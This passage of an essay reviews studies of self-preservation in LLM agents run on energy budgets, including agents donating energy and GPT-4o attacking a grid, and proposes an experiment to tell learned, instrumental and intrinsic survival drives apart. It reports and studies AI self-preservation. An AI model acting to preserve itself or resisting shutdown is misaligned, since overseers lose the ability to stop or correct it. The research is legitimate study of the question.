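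All the prompts made staying active the primary motivation, but they differed in one sentence, which set the goal. In the competitive version, the goal was to maximize the agent's own energy, and no agent donated. In the cooperative version, the goal was to maximize the group's total energy, and 29% of the actions taken by the agent running on Google's Gemma model were donations. Nearly all the donations in this version went to the two largest models, which used more energy than they earned. The Gemma agent ran out of energy in two of its five cooperative runs but in none of its competitive runs.

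Each version was run only five times, but donations rose from none to 29% of actions, which is a large change. If the agents had a strong drive to survive, one sentence about the group should not have displaced it so easily. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated in either version, so the agents seem to have donated to revive others rather than to share wealth.

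The goal explanation works less well for GPT-4o's attacks on the grid, because that prompt gave it no goal. A defender could say the model had an implicit goal, such as doing whatever would be sensible for an agent in that situation. But the model would have learned what is sensible there largely from human text, so the two explanations begin to overlap.

The third possibility, close to what *AGI Needs Hunger* predicts, is that a budget gives an agent the beginning of a norm of its own. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a stricter criterion: whether the standards of success arise from the agent or from outside. In all these studies, researchers decided what counted as running out and what would happen when an agent did.

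That doesn't quite settle the matter, because a goal can start outside a system and later become its own, as the tendency to grow two heads did in the flatworms. An OpenLife agent might gradually build its notes, habits and projects around staying solvent until they no longer depended on what anyone had told it. Twelve weeks, during which the software changed constantly, were not enough to show whether this would happen.

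### An experiment that could separate them

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, argues that an agent's behaviour cannot reliably show whether it pursues survival as an end or as a means. An agent that pursues survival as an end maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ·aliveₜ, where aliveₜ is 1 if the agent is running at step *t* and 0 otherwise. An agent that pursues it as a means maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ·*r*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. In both, γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The two agents will often act alike as long as only running agents can collect rewards.

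Altman looked for the difference in a statistical encoding of agents' paths. The method correctly sorted simple grid agents whose goals were known in advance, but it gave false positives for 40% of one group of control agents. The equations suggest a more direct test, because the two kinds of agent should behave differently when staying on no longer brings any reward.

An experiment could build on this by giving agents a long task and an energy store that falls as they work, then changing three things independently:

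- **The wording.** Half the agents would read that they die at zero. The rest would read the same rules in neutral terms, with a counter called Q and a session that closes.
- **Whether the goal needs the agent.** In half the runs, an equally capable agent would be ready to take over and finish the task.
- **What keeps the agent running.** In half the runs, the researchers would make the energy store irrelevant partway through without announcing it. The run would then continue only while the agent kept a certain set of files in order, and it could discover this only from faults in its own memory.

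| Change | Learned from human text | A means to the goal | A norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Survival behaviour falls | Little change | Little change |
| Another agent can finish the task | Little change | It falls | Little change |
| Something else keeps the agent running | It keeps guarding the energy store | It guards the files while the task needs it | It guards the files even when the task doesn't need it |

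Six runs per condition would be far too few, because reliably telling an 80% rate from a 50% rate would take about 40. The researchers would also have to check that agents had understood the neutral rules, since an agent that didn't realize the session could close would have no reason to prevent it.

The results might be mixed, since a model could have learned from stories to protect whatever keeps it running, even when nobody uses the word "death". Repeating the experiment with models trained on text filtered to remove such stories would help. Tice and colleagues filtered out writing about AI, but removing all human writing about survival would be much harder, because it would take out a good deal of history, medicine and fiction.

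The unannounced change is the most informative part because it tests whether the agent's standards follow what it actually depends on rather than what it is instructed to do. An agent that began protecting the files after its task ended would do something that neither the grid agents nor Li's model has done. This still wouldn't satisfy the autonomy theorists, because an agent can protect its files without making any of the machinery that reads them.
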